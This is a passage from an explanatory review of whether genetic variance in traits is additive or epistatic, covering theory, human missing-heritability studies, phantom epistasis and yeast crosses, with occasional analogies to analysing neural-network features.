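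Hill and colleagues used the theory of mutation and random drift to find out which frequencies matter in practice. A new mutation starts as a single copy, and most mutations disappear before they become common. Without selection, the number of mutant variants at frequency $p$ is proportional to $1/p$. The mutant may raise or lower the trait, so the frequency of the trait-raising variant has a distribution proportional to $1/[p(1-p)]$. This distribution is U-shaped, with frequencies close to 0 or 1 at most loci.

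An additive model fits better when a variant is rare, for two reasons. First, almost nobody has two copies of the variant, so nearly all individuals have either zero or one, and a straight line can pass through any two points. Second, nearly everyone lacks the variant, so interactions with it hardly change the effects of other loci from one individual to the next.

Hill and colleagues calculated the additive share of genetic variance for several models. Their complementary model is like purple flower color in peas, which requires a working copy at both loci. Their duplicate model is like capsule shape in shepherd's purse, where one working copy at any locus is enough.

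| Model | All frequencies 0.5 | All frequencies equally likely | U-shaped, population of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C model above | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Complete dominance, one locus | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Complementary, 2 loci | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Duplicate, 2 loci | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Duplicate, 100 loci | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

They also took three published examples from breeding crosses, chosen because the epistasis was extreme. At frequencies of 0.5, the additive shares were 0.05, 0.11 and 0. Under the U-shaped distribution, the shares rose to 0.78, 0.85 and 0.42.

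The last row of the table is a counterexample. With $L$ duplicate loci at frequencies of 0.5, the additive share is $2L/(2^{2L}-1)$, which is 4/15 for two loci and about $10^{-58}$ for a hundred. A working copy at one locus matters only to an individual with no working copy at any of the other 99, so its average effect is practically zero. The share also tends to zero under the U-shaped distribution, so the additive model fits poorly even when most variants are rare. Hill and colleagues set this model aside because, with many loci, it cannot explain why siblings resemble each other or why traits respond steadily to artificial selection. That is a good reason to think that most measured traits do not work this way, but it depends on facts about organisms. Someone who studies a neural network has no such facts and would have to check for large-scale redundancy directly.

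Their theory also predicts that crosses between inbred lines, which produce populations with allele frequencies of 0.5, should have more non-additive variance than ordinary outbred populations. In maize, the additive share averaged 0.50 in such crosses and 0.57 in open-pollinated populations. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small, and these estimates cover dominance rather than epistasis. Hill and colleagues concluded that they could neither accept nor reject the hypothesis for epistasis. An additive model can fit well despite interactions when variants are rare, but it is less clear how much this explains the good fit in real populations, where there may simply be little epistasis.

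### Other codings fit well too

Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, argue that a large $V_A$ does not show that gene action is additive. The usual regression fits the additive term first, then uses the other terms to explain the remaining variance. Huang and Mackay asked what happens if dominance or interaction is fitted first instead.

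For dominance, they gave the same score to individuals with one and two copies of the dominant variant, and let an additive term explain only what was left. When the gene really is dominant, this coding captures all the genetic variance. When the gene is perfectly additive, it still captures a share of $2q/(1+q)$ by their formulas, where $q$ is the frequency of the recessive variant. That share is two thirds at $q = 0.5$ and higher if the recessive variant is more common.

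The ordinary additive coding captures $2q/(1+q)$ of the variance due to a completely dominant gene, the same share that the dominance coding captures for an additive gene. Both shares equal the squared correlation between the number of copies and the dominance score, which is the same whichever one is used to predict the other.

Huang and Mackay coded interactions by scoring each locus as −1, 0 or +1 and multiplying the scores of two loci. They simulated traits with 1,000 loci in 5,000 individuals, using a U-shaped frequency distribution. Each of the three codings almost always captured more than 40 per cent of the genetic variance, whether the simulated genes were additive, dominant or interacting in pairs. The additive coding did best when the coding did not match how the genes acted, probably because it does not require knowing which variant is dominant or which loci interact.

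They repeated the analysis with real data on the height of 5,497 people. They did not know which variants were dominant or which pairs interacted, so they treated the rarer variant at every locus as recessive and paired loci at random. Both codings still explained a substantial part of the variance in height, and their point estimates were larger than the one for the additive coding.

Random pairs work partly because nearly everyone scores −1 at the locus of a rare variant. For those people, the product of the two scores is the other locus's score with the sign reversed, so the interaction term is almost a single-locus term. The height result is therefore not evidence that height depends on epistasis, and Huang and Mackay do not treat it as such. They describe their codings as useless except to illustrate the fallacy.

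These papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Hill and colleagues showed that a large additive variance is expected under most patterns of gene action, so finding one does little to distinguish between those patterns. Additive variance can arise from mechanisms that are not additive. *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance in Mimulus* reports that in the monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus*, interactions between pairs of loci contributed substantially to the additive variance and, for most traits, increased it on average.

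### What additive variance predicts

Huang and Mackay accept that additive variance is useful for prediction, even if it reveals little about mechanism. *Statistical Genetics and Evolution of Quantitative Traits* (2011) describes it as the component that persists when reproduction reshuffles genes. Half-siblings share a quarter of the additive variance but only a sixteenth of the variance due to pairwise interactions.

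Breeders use $h^2$ to predict the effect of selection without knowing which genes are involved. The expected change in one generation is $h^2$ times the amount by which the selected parents exceed the population mean. If $h^2$ is 0.4 and the chosen cows give 10 litres more milk than average, their daughters should give about 4 litres more, assuming the bulls are equally superior.

The geneticist James Crow thought much of the dispute came from these different purposes. In a 2010 abstract, which *Epistasis vs additivity* (2011) reproduces, he contrasted developmental geneticists, who want to understand how genes act and interact, with breeders and students of quantitative evolution. In his title, Crow called epistasis "unimportant in polygenic directional selection".

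Hansen (2013) replies in *Why Epistasis Is Important for Selection and Adaptation* that this holds for one generation but not necessarily for many. As selection changes the frequencies at one locus, it changes the effects of variants at other loci. If trait-raising variants tend to strengthen one another, the additive variance grows and the response to selection accelerates; if they tend to weaken one another, the response slows. If there is no overall tendency, the trait can behave like an additive one for hundreds of generations.

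The epistatic variance cannot distinguish these cases because it depends on the squares of the interaction coefficients, and squaring removes their signs. Hansen cites an experiment that selected chickens for body size over 42 generations, in which four interacting loci produced a considerably larger response than they would have without epistasis. It is uncertain how often this happens, and Barton (2017) argues in *How does epistasis influence the response to selection?* that epistasis may have only a modest effect on total long-term change.

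Hansen compares the additive model to the first term of a Taylor approximation, which fits well over a small range of variation and worse over a large one. Similarly, an additive model that describes small changes near a neural network's normal state might fail when a researcher removes a quarter of the network's components.

### Which variance survives selection

Hill and colleagues ignored selection when they derived their U-shaped distribution, although they argued that many forms of selection would not change the conclusion. Hemani, Knott and Haley (2013), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Epistasis and the Missing Heritability*, disagree for traits that affect survival or reproduction. They simulated 56 genotype-phenotype maps, 51 of them two-locus patterns of epistasis, and let the phenotype determine fitness for up to 200 generations.

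Selection quickly eliminates a harmful variant that acts additively. Under many of the epistatic patterns, however, harmful variants stayed at intermediate frequencies for a long time. The frequencies settled where each locus had little average effect of its own, because selection had little to act on there. Almost all the additive variance eventually disappeared, and the remaining genetic variance was mostly non-additive. Hemani and colleagues then used an algorithm to search for maps that would retain as much additive variance as possible. Even in the best ones, most of the surviving genetic variance was non-additive.

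They conclude that the variant frequencies at which Hill's models look additive are unstable under selection. But their simulations add no new mutations, whereas in Hill's theory new mutations constantly replenish rare variants. Each account could be right about different traits. Hill's seems more plausible for traits under weak selection, and the simulations may be a better guide to long-lasting variation in fitness.

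Hemani and colleagues also point out that geneticists usually measure marker variants that correlate imperfectly with the causal variants nearby. If each marker captures 80 per cent of the variance at its causal locus, it retains 80 per cent of the variance from an additive effect, but a pair of markers retains only about 64 per cent of the variance from a pure pairwise interaction. Imperfect markers therefore make a trait look more additive than it is. Researchers who extract features from a network's activations may face the same bias, because an extracted feature can be an imperfect proxy for whatever the network computes with.

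### Two features joined by AND

The following calculation illustrates how well Hill's result might carry over to networks, but it is not a published finding about them. If an output is the AND of two features that are active independently, each on a fraction $p$ of inputs, then the output is 1 on a fraction $p^2$ of inputs and its variance is $p^2(1-p^2)$.

Turning on one feature changes the output by 1 if the other is active and by 0 if not, so its average effect is $p$. Each feature has variance $p(1-p)$ and contributes $p^2 \cdot p(1-p)$ to the additive variance. With two features, the additive share is

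$$\frac{2p^3(1-p)}{p^2(1-p^2)} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The additive share is only 0.02 when each feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs ($p = 0.01$). It rises to 0.18 at $p = 0.1$, 0.67 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.95 at $p = 0.9$. When both features are active at $p = 0.1$, the best sum predicts 0.19 instead of 1.

The formula has the same form as the one for dominance because, under random mating, a recessive trait is an AND of two gene copies, one from each parent. A dominant trait is an OR, so $p$ and $1-p$ swap places in the formula.

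| Output is 1 when | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| both features are active (AND) | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| at least one is active (OR) | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| exactly one is active | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

As features become rarer, the sum fits better in the last two rows but worse in the first. A rare feature usually appears in a background where the other feature is inactive. In the OR system, it still has its full effect there, and the sum captures that effect. In the AND system, it has no effect there, so all the variance comes from the rare inputs where both features are active. More generally, if two rare features have any effect on their own, the variance from those effects shrinks in proportion to $p$, while the variance from the interaction shrinks in proportion to $p^2$. The sum therefore fits well once $p$ is small enough, but it fails if the features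 have no effect on their own.

Larger combinations are worse. For an AND of $k$ features the additive share is $kp^{k-1}(1-p)/(1-p^k)$, which is 0.03 for three features at $p = 0.1$. Even at $p = 0.9$, it falls to 0.59 for ten features. (The corresponding formula for OR, with $2L$ gene copies at a frequency of 0.5, gives Hill's result for $L$ duplicate loci.)

Hill and colleagues note that their conclusion depends on a symmetrical frequency distribution, where trait-raising variants are as likely to be nearly universal as rare. An AND of two features has an average additive share of 0.80 under the U-shaped distribution, but features that are active on most inputs supply most of that additive variance. Methods for extracting features from language models usually produce ones that are inactive on most inputs, which leaves only the low-frequency end of the U, where a sum fits AND poorly. If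 a researcher removes only a few components at a time, such as attention heads, each component is present in most of the measurements, so a sum would fit AND well but miss redundancy.

A good overall fit can also hide an additive model's failures on rare combinations of features. These combinations contribute little to the total variance, so the model could explain most of a network's behaviour across ordinary inputs and still be wrong nearly every time two particular rare features occur together.

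The calculation assumes that the features are independent, but real features often occur together. Hill and colleagues point out that correlations between loci turn epistatic variance into additive or dominance variance, because some combinations no longer occur. In the extreme case, the output is the AND of two features that are always either both active or both inactive. A sum that gives each feature a weight of 1/2 then fits every natural input exactly, but wrongly predicts that ablating one feature will only halve the output.

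## Human populations and the missing heritability dispute

Human geneticists cannot arrange crosses between people or delete their genes, so they rely on the resemblance between relatives and on natural variation in DNA. From about 2008 these two kinds of evidence seemed to disagree, because relatives resembled each other far more than the variants geneticists had found could explain. Epistasis was one proposed explanation.

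### Heritability from relatives

The classical method compares twins. Identical twins share all their variants, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the variants that differ between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar environments, the extra resemblance of identical twins must come from the other half. Doubling it gives an estimate of narrow-sense heritability,

$$h^2 = 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ})$$

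where $r_{MZ}$ and $r_{DZ}$ are the correlations between identical (monozygotic) and fraternal (dizygotic) twins. Correlations of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, give a heritability of 0.6.

This estimate is too high if identical twins have more similar environments than fraternal twins do, or if genes interact. Fraternal twins share half of the additive variance but only a quarter of the variance from pairwise interactions, so the formula counts the additive variance once and the pairwise variance one and a half times. If the additive share of a trait's variance is 0.4 and the pairwise share is 0.2, the formula gives 0.7, which is higher than even the broad-sense heritability of 0.6.

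Pedigree studies apply the same logic to siblings, cousins and more distant relatives. They have a similar weakness, because close relatives tend to share homes and habits as well as genes.

### Heritability from DNA

A genome-wide association study measures hundreds of thousands of common variants in many people and tests each one separately for a correlation with a trait. Most of these variants are single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), positions where people differ by one DNA letter. If a variant has frequency $f$ and each copy changes the trait by $\beta$ standard deviations, it explains a fraction $2f(1-f)\beta^2$ of the trait's variance. A variant with a frequency of 0.3 and an effect of 0.03 explains about 0.04 per cent, so a thousand such variants would be needed to explain 38 per cent.

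Early genome-wide association studies found few variants, and their effects were small. In 2009 Teri Manolio and colleagues reported in *Finding the missing heritability of complex diseases* that about 40 loci explained only 5 per cent of the variance in height, although family studies put its heritability at around 80 per cent. Geneticists called the difference missing heritability.

A second method soon showed that part of the missing heritability was already in the data. It tests whether unrelated people who are slightly more similar in their DNA are also more similar in the trait, rather than testing variants one at a time. The resulting estimate, called SNP-based heritability, includes variants whose individual effects are too small to detect. In 2010 Jian Yang and colleagues used this method to show that common SNPs together explained about 45 per cent of the variance in height.

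The SNP-based figure split the gap in two. The difference between the heritability explained by individually identified variants and the SNP-based figure should disappear as samples grow, and a study of more than five million people closed that difference for height. The difference between the SNP-based and family-based figures was harder to explain. *SCAMPI*, a paper on a method for detecting interactions, gives an SNP-based estimate of about 0.3 for body mass index (BMI) and twin estimates from 0.47 to 0.90. For the nerve disease ALS, the figures are 0.21 and 0.38 to 0.85.

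Geneticists had four main explanations for the missing heritability, which make different predictions. If the missing variants are common but have tiny effects, geneticists will find them with larger samples. If the variants are rare, geneticists will need to sequence whole genomes, because standard SNP tests mostly miss rare variants. If epistasis has inflated the heritability estimates from family studies, part of the gap will remain even after geneticists have found every variant. The same is true if shared environments have inflated the estimates, but then the excess isn't genetic.

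### Phantom heritability

Zuk, Hechter and colleagues (2012), in *The mystery of missing heritability*, made the best-known case for epistasis. They called the part of the gap that no additional variant could ever fill "phantom heritability". Their limiting-pathway model assumes that a trait depends on several biological inputs, such as the components of a molecular complex, and that the scarcest one sets the outcome. Each input is an ordinary additive trait with many variants, but the trait itself is the minimum of the inputs. (If the inputs were simply on or off, the minimum would be an AND.)

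In one of their examples, four inputs each have a heritability of 50 per cent. Identical twins correlate at 0.624 and fraternal twins at 0.354, so the twin formula gives a heritability of 54 per cent. The true additive heritability is only 25.4 per cent, so a geneticist who had found every variant would think more than half of the heritability was still missing.

Zuk and colleagues also applied the model to Crohn's disease. The 71 loci known at the time explained 21.5 per cent of the heritability under an additive model. Under a three-pathway model, they explained 57.5 per cent, and interactions accounted for 80 per cent of the apparently missing heritability. The available data could not distinguish between the two models. For schizophrenia, an additive model and a two-pathway model both fit the risks to relatives well, but the phantom heritability was zero in the first and 46 per cent in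 the second.

Testing for the interactions directly would not have settled the dispute at the time. Zuk and colleagues considered two variants in different pathways that each raise the risk of a disease 1.3-fold, a large effect by the standards of the field. Detecting the variants takes about 4,900 people, but detecting their interaction takes roughly 450,000. A study of 100,000 people could therefore find all the loci but almost no epistasis, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the disease was additive.

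The model shows that large phantom heritability is possible, and Zuk and colleagues did not claim that it was the main explanation. Stringer, Derks and colleagues (2013), in *Assumptions and Properties of Limiting Pathway Models for Analysis of Epistasis*, argued that it was unlikely to be large. The original model assumes that the pathways are independent and have the same average level. If two pathways differ by one standard deviation on average, the phantom heritability falls by about half, because one of them is usually the limiting one. Positive correlations between pathways also reduce it, and these seem likely because one gene often affects several pathways. (Negative correlations increase it.)

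Stringer and colleagues also showed that, for highly heritable traits, the model produces large phantom heritability only if siblings' shared environment has a large effect. Epistasis alone makes fraternal twins less than half as similar as identical twins, so shared environment has to raise the fraternal twins' correlation to the values researchers observe. If additive effects account for 0.3 of a trait's variance, pairwise interactions for 0.2 and shared environment for 0.1, the correlation is 0.6 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins, the same as for a purely additive trait with a heritability of 0.6.

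This possible cancellation limits what twin data can show. In *Considerations in the search for epistasis*, Balvert, Cooper-Knock and colleagues (2024) cite a meta-analysis in which identical twins were about twice as similar as fraternal twins for 69 per cent of traits, as an additive model predicts. They caution that this fit does not prove the model is correct. Still, epistasis and shared environment would have to balance in trait after trait to produce this result, which seems less likely than both being small.

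### Sequencing whole genomes

*Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first published online in *Nature* in November 2025) is the most direct test of the rare-variant explanation. It used whole-genome sequences from 347,630 unrelated people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a database of health and genetic information, and covered about 40 million variants with frequencies above 0.01 per cent. The sample contains about 70 copies of a variant at that threshold.

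One study estimated additive heritability for 34 traits and diseases by comparing the DNA similarity of unrelated people with their similarity in each trait. For comparison, it also estimated heritability from the pedigrees of 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database, so the traits were measured in the same way.

On average, the sequence data captured 88 per cent of the pedigree-based narrow-sense heritability. Common variants, with frequencies of at least 1 per cent, accounted for 68 percentage points of this and rare variants for 20.

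| Trait | Pedigree estimate | Sequence estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDL cholesterol | 0.239 | 0.228 | 0.95 |
| Body mass index | 0.392 | 0.339 | 0.86 |
| Height | 0.882 | 0.709 | 0.80 |
| Number of children | 0.152 | 0.075 | 0.49 |
| Telomere length | 0.377 | 0.127 | 0.34 |

(Telomeres are the protective ends of chromosomes.) The 88 per cent is the average across traits of the ratio of the sequence estimate to the pedigree estimate, and for some traits the sequence estimate was higher. For the liver enzyme alanine aminotransferase, the ratio was 1.29, with a standard error of 0.26. Dividing the average sequence estimate by the average pedigree estimate gives about 85 per cent instead.

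For 15 traits with fairly precise pedigree estimates, the two figures did not differ significantly, and Wainschtein and colleagues suggest that these traits may no longer have missing heritability. The remaining gap for other traits could come from rarer variants, large structural changes in DNA, the roughly 8 per cent of the genome absent from the reference sequence they used, or non-additive effects. A secondary analysis that added variants with frequencies below 0.01 per cent changed most estimates little but raised the estimate for number of children from 0.074 to 0.126. Wainschtein and colleagues advise caution about that analysis because it also produced negative heritability estimates for many traits.

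The estimated average contribution of rare variants may be too high. Wainschtein and colleagues started with 41 traits and kept the 34 with significant overall heritability and at least marginally significant rare-variant heritability. This selection favours traits where rare variants matter or where chance inflated the estimate.

Estimating total heritability is also much easier than finding the variants responsible for it. In a sample of 452,618 people, Wainschtein and colleagues found 11,243 associations with common variants and 886 with rare ones. On average, these associations explained 31 per cent of the common-variant heritability and 11 per cent of the rare-variant heritability.

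### What the sequencing result means for epistasis

The sequence estimate measures almost only additive variance. The similarity that pairwise interactions create between two people is proportional to the square of their relatedness, so two people with a relatedness of 0.01 share 1 per cent of the additive variance but only 0.01 per cent of the variance from pairwise interactions. Because interacting genes can also produce additive variance, the estimate does not test for functional epistasis.

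It might seem that a ratio of 88 per cent rules out large phantom heritability. In the example with four pathways, sequencing every variant would explain only 47 per cent of the twin estimate. But Wainschtein and colleagues did not use the twin formula. For most traits, their pedigree model has one term proportional to relatedness and another proportional to its square, which is meant to absorb interactions and some effects of shared environment. If epistatic variance were large, this second term could remove it from the pedigree estimate, and the ratio would still be close to 1. (For height, educational attainment and a test of fluid intelligence, they corrected for people's tendency to choose similar partners instead.)

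The main dispute is over the size of the pedigree estimates. The geneticist Sasha Gusev argues in The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* that rare variants were never the main explanation for missing heritability and that twin estimates were about twice as high as they should be. Gusev compares the sequencing study with two studies that use the random inheritance of DNA within families. In 2018, Alexander Young and colleagues in effect compared people after accounting for their parents' DNA, which removes most of the influence of family environment. In 2025, Loïc Yengo and colleagues used the fact that some pairs of siblings share more of their DNA than others. All three approaches put average heritability at about 30 per cent, while twin studies of similar traits give 50 to 60 per cent.

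The two family methods also respond differently to epistasis. Young's method gets most of its information from people in different families, who share hardly any interactions. The sibling method counts pairwise interaction variance in full. If interactions explained the whole gap between 30 per cent and the twin estimates, they would account for 13 to 20 per cent of trait variance, and the sibling method would give 43 to 50 per cent instead of 30. **The lower sibling estimate is some of the best evidence that epistatic variance is not the main reason for missing heritability**, although the two studies mostly covered different traits.

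BMI may be an exception. According to The Infinitesimal, estimates of its heritability are 29 to 34 per cent from the sequencing and parental-DNA methods, 39 to 55 per cent from the sibling method and 65 to 75 per cent from twin studies. If interactions mattered, the estimates should rise in this order, but estimates for single traits are uncertain.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* reports that commentators on both sides claimed the sequencing study as a victory. One side stressed that geneticists had found most of the heritability they were looking for, and the other stressed that there was less to find than twin studies had suggested. The pedigree estimates average about 60 per cent of typical twin estimates. For fluid intelligence, measurement error explains part of the gap, because the UK Biobank used a short and unreliable test. Correcting for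 this error would raise the heritability estimate to about 55 per cent.

Environmental explanations also fit some traits better than others. Similarity between partners and regional differences could plausibly inflate estimates for education, but the pedigree estimates are just as far below twin estimates for traits such as white blood cell count. Critics of twin studies have good evidence that twin estimates are too high on average, but no convincing explanation yet of why this happens for so many kinds of trait.

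### Direct searches for epistatic variance

Biobanks are now large enough for geneticists to look for epistatic variance directly. *Estimation of non-additive genetic variance in human complex traits* (Hivert, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70 traits in up to 254,679 unrelated people from the UK Biobank, using 1.1 million common variants. On average, additive effects explained about 21 per cent of trait variance and dominance explained 0.1 per cent. The estimate for pairwise epistasis was about 6 per cent, not significantly different from zero.

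That result does not rule out substantial epistatic variance, since the upper limit of the confidence interval was about 12 per cent, more than half the additive figure. Estimates for individual traits were much less certain. For bone mineral density, the estimated epistatic variance was −58 per cent of the total, which is almost certainly noise because a variance cannot be negative.

The noise comes from squaring relatedness. The relatedness of two unrelated people in this sample typically differs from the average by about 0.0045, which squared is about 0.00002, so pairs of people hardly vary in how many interactions they share. Hivert and colleagues calculated that detecting an epistatic contribution of 5 per cent fairly reliably would take about two million unrelated people.

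A more powerful approach is to test, one variant at a time, whether a variant's effect depends on the rest of the genome. *Detecting epistasis with the marginal epistasis test in genetic mapping studies* (Crawford, Zeng and colleagues, 2017) introduced a test that adds up a variant's pairwise interactions with all other variants. It can detect many weak interactions together without identifying any of them, but it was too slow for biobanks.

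Fu, Pazokitoroudi and colleagues (2025), in *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals of polygenic interaction*, developed a much faster version. They tested 15,601 variants already associated with at least one of 53 traits, in 291,273 people, and found 16 significant signals across 12 traits. All 12 traits are blood measurements, such as cholesterol, urate and testosterone. Five of the signals involved traits with enough data in All of Us, an American database, and all five replicated there.

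In these 16 cases, the interactions explained between 0.3 and 1.4 per cent of trait variance per variant, on average about 12 times as much as the variant's own additive effect. But most of these variants' interaction partners are unknown. Fu and colleagues tested two plausible partners for a variant in *PNPLA3*, a gene involved in liver disease. Both interactions were nominally significant, but together they explained less than 1 per cent of the variance attributed to that variant's interactions.

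Ferreira, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactions with polygenic background impact quantitative traits in the UK Biobank*, tested whether a variant's effect depends on a score combining a group of other variants. They found 144 interactions affecting 52 of 97 traits, including some at well-known disease genes such as *APOE* and *FTO*. Their test should be more sensitive when a variant consistently strengthens or consistently weakens the effects of many others.

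These results are reasonably consistent. The effects of some variants clearly depend on genetic background. Fu and colleagues found only 16 cases among thousands of candidates, but they used a strict threshold and a test that could miss weak or local interactions. Total epistatic variance in human traits could still be close to zero or a substantial fraction of the additive variance.

### Interactions caused by an unmeasured variant

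An unmeasured variant that acts additively can look like an interaction between markers. Variants close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, a correlation known as linkage disequilibrium, so a single marker or two markers jointly can stand in for a nearby causal variant.

Suppose 40 per cent of chromosomes carry neither of two markers, 20 per cent carry only the first, 20 per cent carry only the second and 20 per cent carry both. An unmeasured variant that raises the trait is present on half of the chromosomes with both markers and on no others. On average, chromosomes with both markers are then associated with a higher trait value, while those with only one are not. A researcher who sees only the markers would find a perfect AND interaction between them, although the only variant affecting the trait acts additively.

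Researchers call this phantom epistasis (a different problem from phantom heritability). In a well-known case discussed in *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis (& Perils of Big Data)*, Gibran Hemani and colleagues reported 30 pairs of interacting variants that influence gene expression. The interactions replicated in two independent studies. A later team also replicated many of them, but found from sequence data that in each case a single third variant could explain the apparent epistasis.

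Replication did not help because other samples of similar ancestry have similar linkage disequilibrium. Larger samples do not help either, because they make a false interaction more significant. Discarding strongly correlated pairs of markers is not enough, because the markers in the example above have a squared correlation of only about 0.03.

In *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies*, Ignatieva and Ferreira (2025) say that researchers have lacked a reliable way to tell true from phantom epistasis between nearby variants. They propose reconstructing how the chromosomes in a sample descend from common ancestors, then checking whether an unmeasured variant on that family tree could have produced the interaction.

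Fu and colleagues dealt with the problem by excluding the region around each tested variant and removing its additive effects. This reduced their 21 initial signals to 16. Twelve of the 16 also showed significant interactions with variants on other chromosomes, which ordinary linkage does not explain. The exclusion also discards any real interactions between neighbouring variants.

*Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* reports interactions between nearby variants in all 25 UK Biobank traits it examined. In comments published with the paper, a reviewer objected that its model does not properly separate additive from non-additive variance, because interactions themselves generate additive variance. The result is therefore weaker evidence for epistatic variance than it might seem.

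### The omnigenic model

Association studies have found a very large number of variants for most traits. In *An Expanded View of Complex Traits* (2017), Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard noted that most stretches of 100,000 DNA letters seem to contain variants that affect height. To explain why so many variants affect most traits, they proposed the omnigenic model, in which a small set of "core" genes affects a trait directly. Other genes active in the relevant cells affect it indirectly, through regulatory networks that connect them to the core genes. Each of these "peripheral" genes has a tiny effect, but there are so many that together they account for most of the heritability.

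The regulatory networks in this model can be arbitrarily nonlinear. If each variant changes a core gene's activity only slightly, the changes will still roughly add up, for the same reason that a curve looks straight over a short distance. An additive model could then predict the trait well without representing the network.

The sequencing data are broadly compatible with this picture. Wainschtein and colleagues found that variants outside protein-coding sequences contributed about 83 per cent of the heritability, and many such variants affect how active genes are. But these findings do not show that the genes involved are peripheral. In *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model* (2018), Naomi Wray and colleagues argued that the distinction between core and peripheral genes may be too simple for common diseases.

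A gene's contribution to heritability is also a poor guide to its importance in the mechanism. Zuk and colleagues cite the gene for HMG-CoA reductase, an enzyme that helps make cholesterol. Variants in the gene explain a tiny fraction of the differences in people's cholesterol levels, but drugs that block the enzyme lower cholesterol powerfully. Natural variants alter the enzyme's activity much less than the drugs do.

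### Polygenic scores in other populations

A polygenic score predicts a trait by multiplying the number of copies a person has of each variant by the variant's estimated effect, then adding the results. Scores can be useful even if nobody knows which variants are causal, but they usually become less accurate in populations unlike the one used to estimate the effects. In *Clinical use of current polygenic risk scores may exacerbate health disparities* (2019), Alicia Martin and colleagues reported that scores based on European data were about 4.5 times less accurate, on average, in people of African ancestry.

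Epistasis could cause this loss of accuracy, because a variant's average effect depends on the frequencies of the variants it interacts with. But accuracy can also fall without any interaction. Suppose a causal variant works the same way in two populations, but a marker's correlation with it is 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other. The marker can explain 81 per cent of the variance due to the causal variant in the first population and only 25 per cent in the second, because the share it explains is the square of the correlation.

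A variant with a frequency of 0.3 in one population and 0.05 in another explains less than a quarter as much variance in the second, even if each copy has the same effect. In *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores in ancestry divergent populations* (2020), Ying Wang and colleagues estimated that differences in linkage and frequency explain 70 to 80 per cent of polygenic scores' loss of accuracy in people of African ancestry for traits such as BMI and type 2 diabetes.

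The rest could come from epistasis or from environments that change the effects of genes. Hakhamanesh Mostafavi and colleagues found in 2020 that the accuracy of some scores varies with age, sex and socioeconomic status even among people of similar ancestry, where linkage hardly differs. A better test of interaction would compare the effects of causal variants between populations. Wainschtein and colleagues did this for two variants that affect the enzyme alkaline phosphatase. The variants are rare in Europeans but have frequencies above 3 per cent in people of African ancestry, and their effects were very similar in both groups. This result is what one would expect if the effects depended little on genetic background, but two variants are far too few for a general conclusion.

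## Yeast crosses and gene deletions

Geneticists can choose which variants, combinations and environments to study in baker's yeast, but in people they have to accept what they find. They can mate two yeast strains to produce thousands of offspring, use a robot to grow each one several times on identical plates, and delete chosen genes singly or together. Crosses suggest that genetic interactions account for a modest share of trait variance, while geneticists have found hundreds of thousands of interactions in deletion experiments.

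### Why crosses have more power

When two yeast strains mate, each offspring inherits one parent's variant or the other's at every locus where the parents differ, so each variant is present in about half of the offspring. For two loci on different chromosomes, each of the four combinations is present in about a quarter, or 1,000 strains out of 4,000. In a population where both variants had a frequency of 1 per cent, only one genome in 10,000 would carry both. With one copy of each gene per genome, the variance due to an interaction is proportional to $p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the variants' frequencies. The same interaction therefore produces over 600 times as much variance in the cross as in that population.

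Geneticists can also copy each offspring indefinitely and measure the same genotype repeatedly. The agreement between copies sets an upper limit on broad-sense heritability. All the strains grow on the same medium, so family environment cannot inflate the estimate. The offspring in these studies carry one copy of each gene, which rules out dominance. Any gap between broad-sense and narrow-sense heritability must then come from epistasis, from additive effects that the markers miss, or from some other cause of lasting differences between strains.

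The main limitation of a cross between two strains is that it covers a narrow range of genetic variation, with at most two variants per locus. Hill and colleagues' theory implies that the same interactions would usually account for a smaller share of the variance in an outbred population.

### Variance shares in one large cross

Bloom, Kotenko and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation*, measured 20 traits in 4,390 offspring of a cross between a laboratory strain and a vineyard strain. Each trait was colony size under a different growth condition. As in the human studies, they estimated both kinds of variance from how much of the genome pairs of offspring share. The method works much better here because genome sharing varies far more among siblings from a cross than among unrelated people.

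| Source of variance | Median share of trait variance | Range across 20 traits |
|---|---|---|
| Additive effects | 43.3% | 8.6–70.4% |
| Pairwise interactions | 9.2% | 2.2–21.2% |
| Other repeatable differences between strains | 8.8% | 0.05–21.4% |

The pairwise share was less than half the additive share for every trait. The pairwise share may be a little high, because Bloom and colleagues favoured traits that had shown signs of interactions in an earlier, smaller study. The share in the last row could include interactions among three or more loci, but a preliminary analysis suggested that three-way interactions explain little of it for most traits.

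They also looked for the individual loci and found 797 additive effects across the 20 traits, which captured about 92 per cent of the additive variance, and 205 pairwise interactions, which captured about 40 per cent of the interaction variance. The largest additive effect explained 26 per cent of a trait's variance, while the largest interaction explained 3.3 per cent.

At least one locus had a detectable effect of its own in all but 16 of the 205 interactions. Bloom and colleagues sensibly conclude that geneticists should start with additive loci when they search for interactions. But this pattern is weak evidence of how the genes work, because at an allele frequency of 0.5 even AND and OR interactions give each locus a substantial average effect.

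### Large errors for individual genotypes

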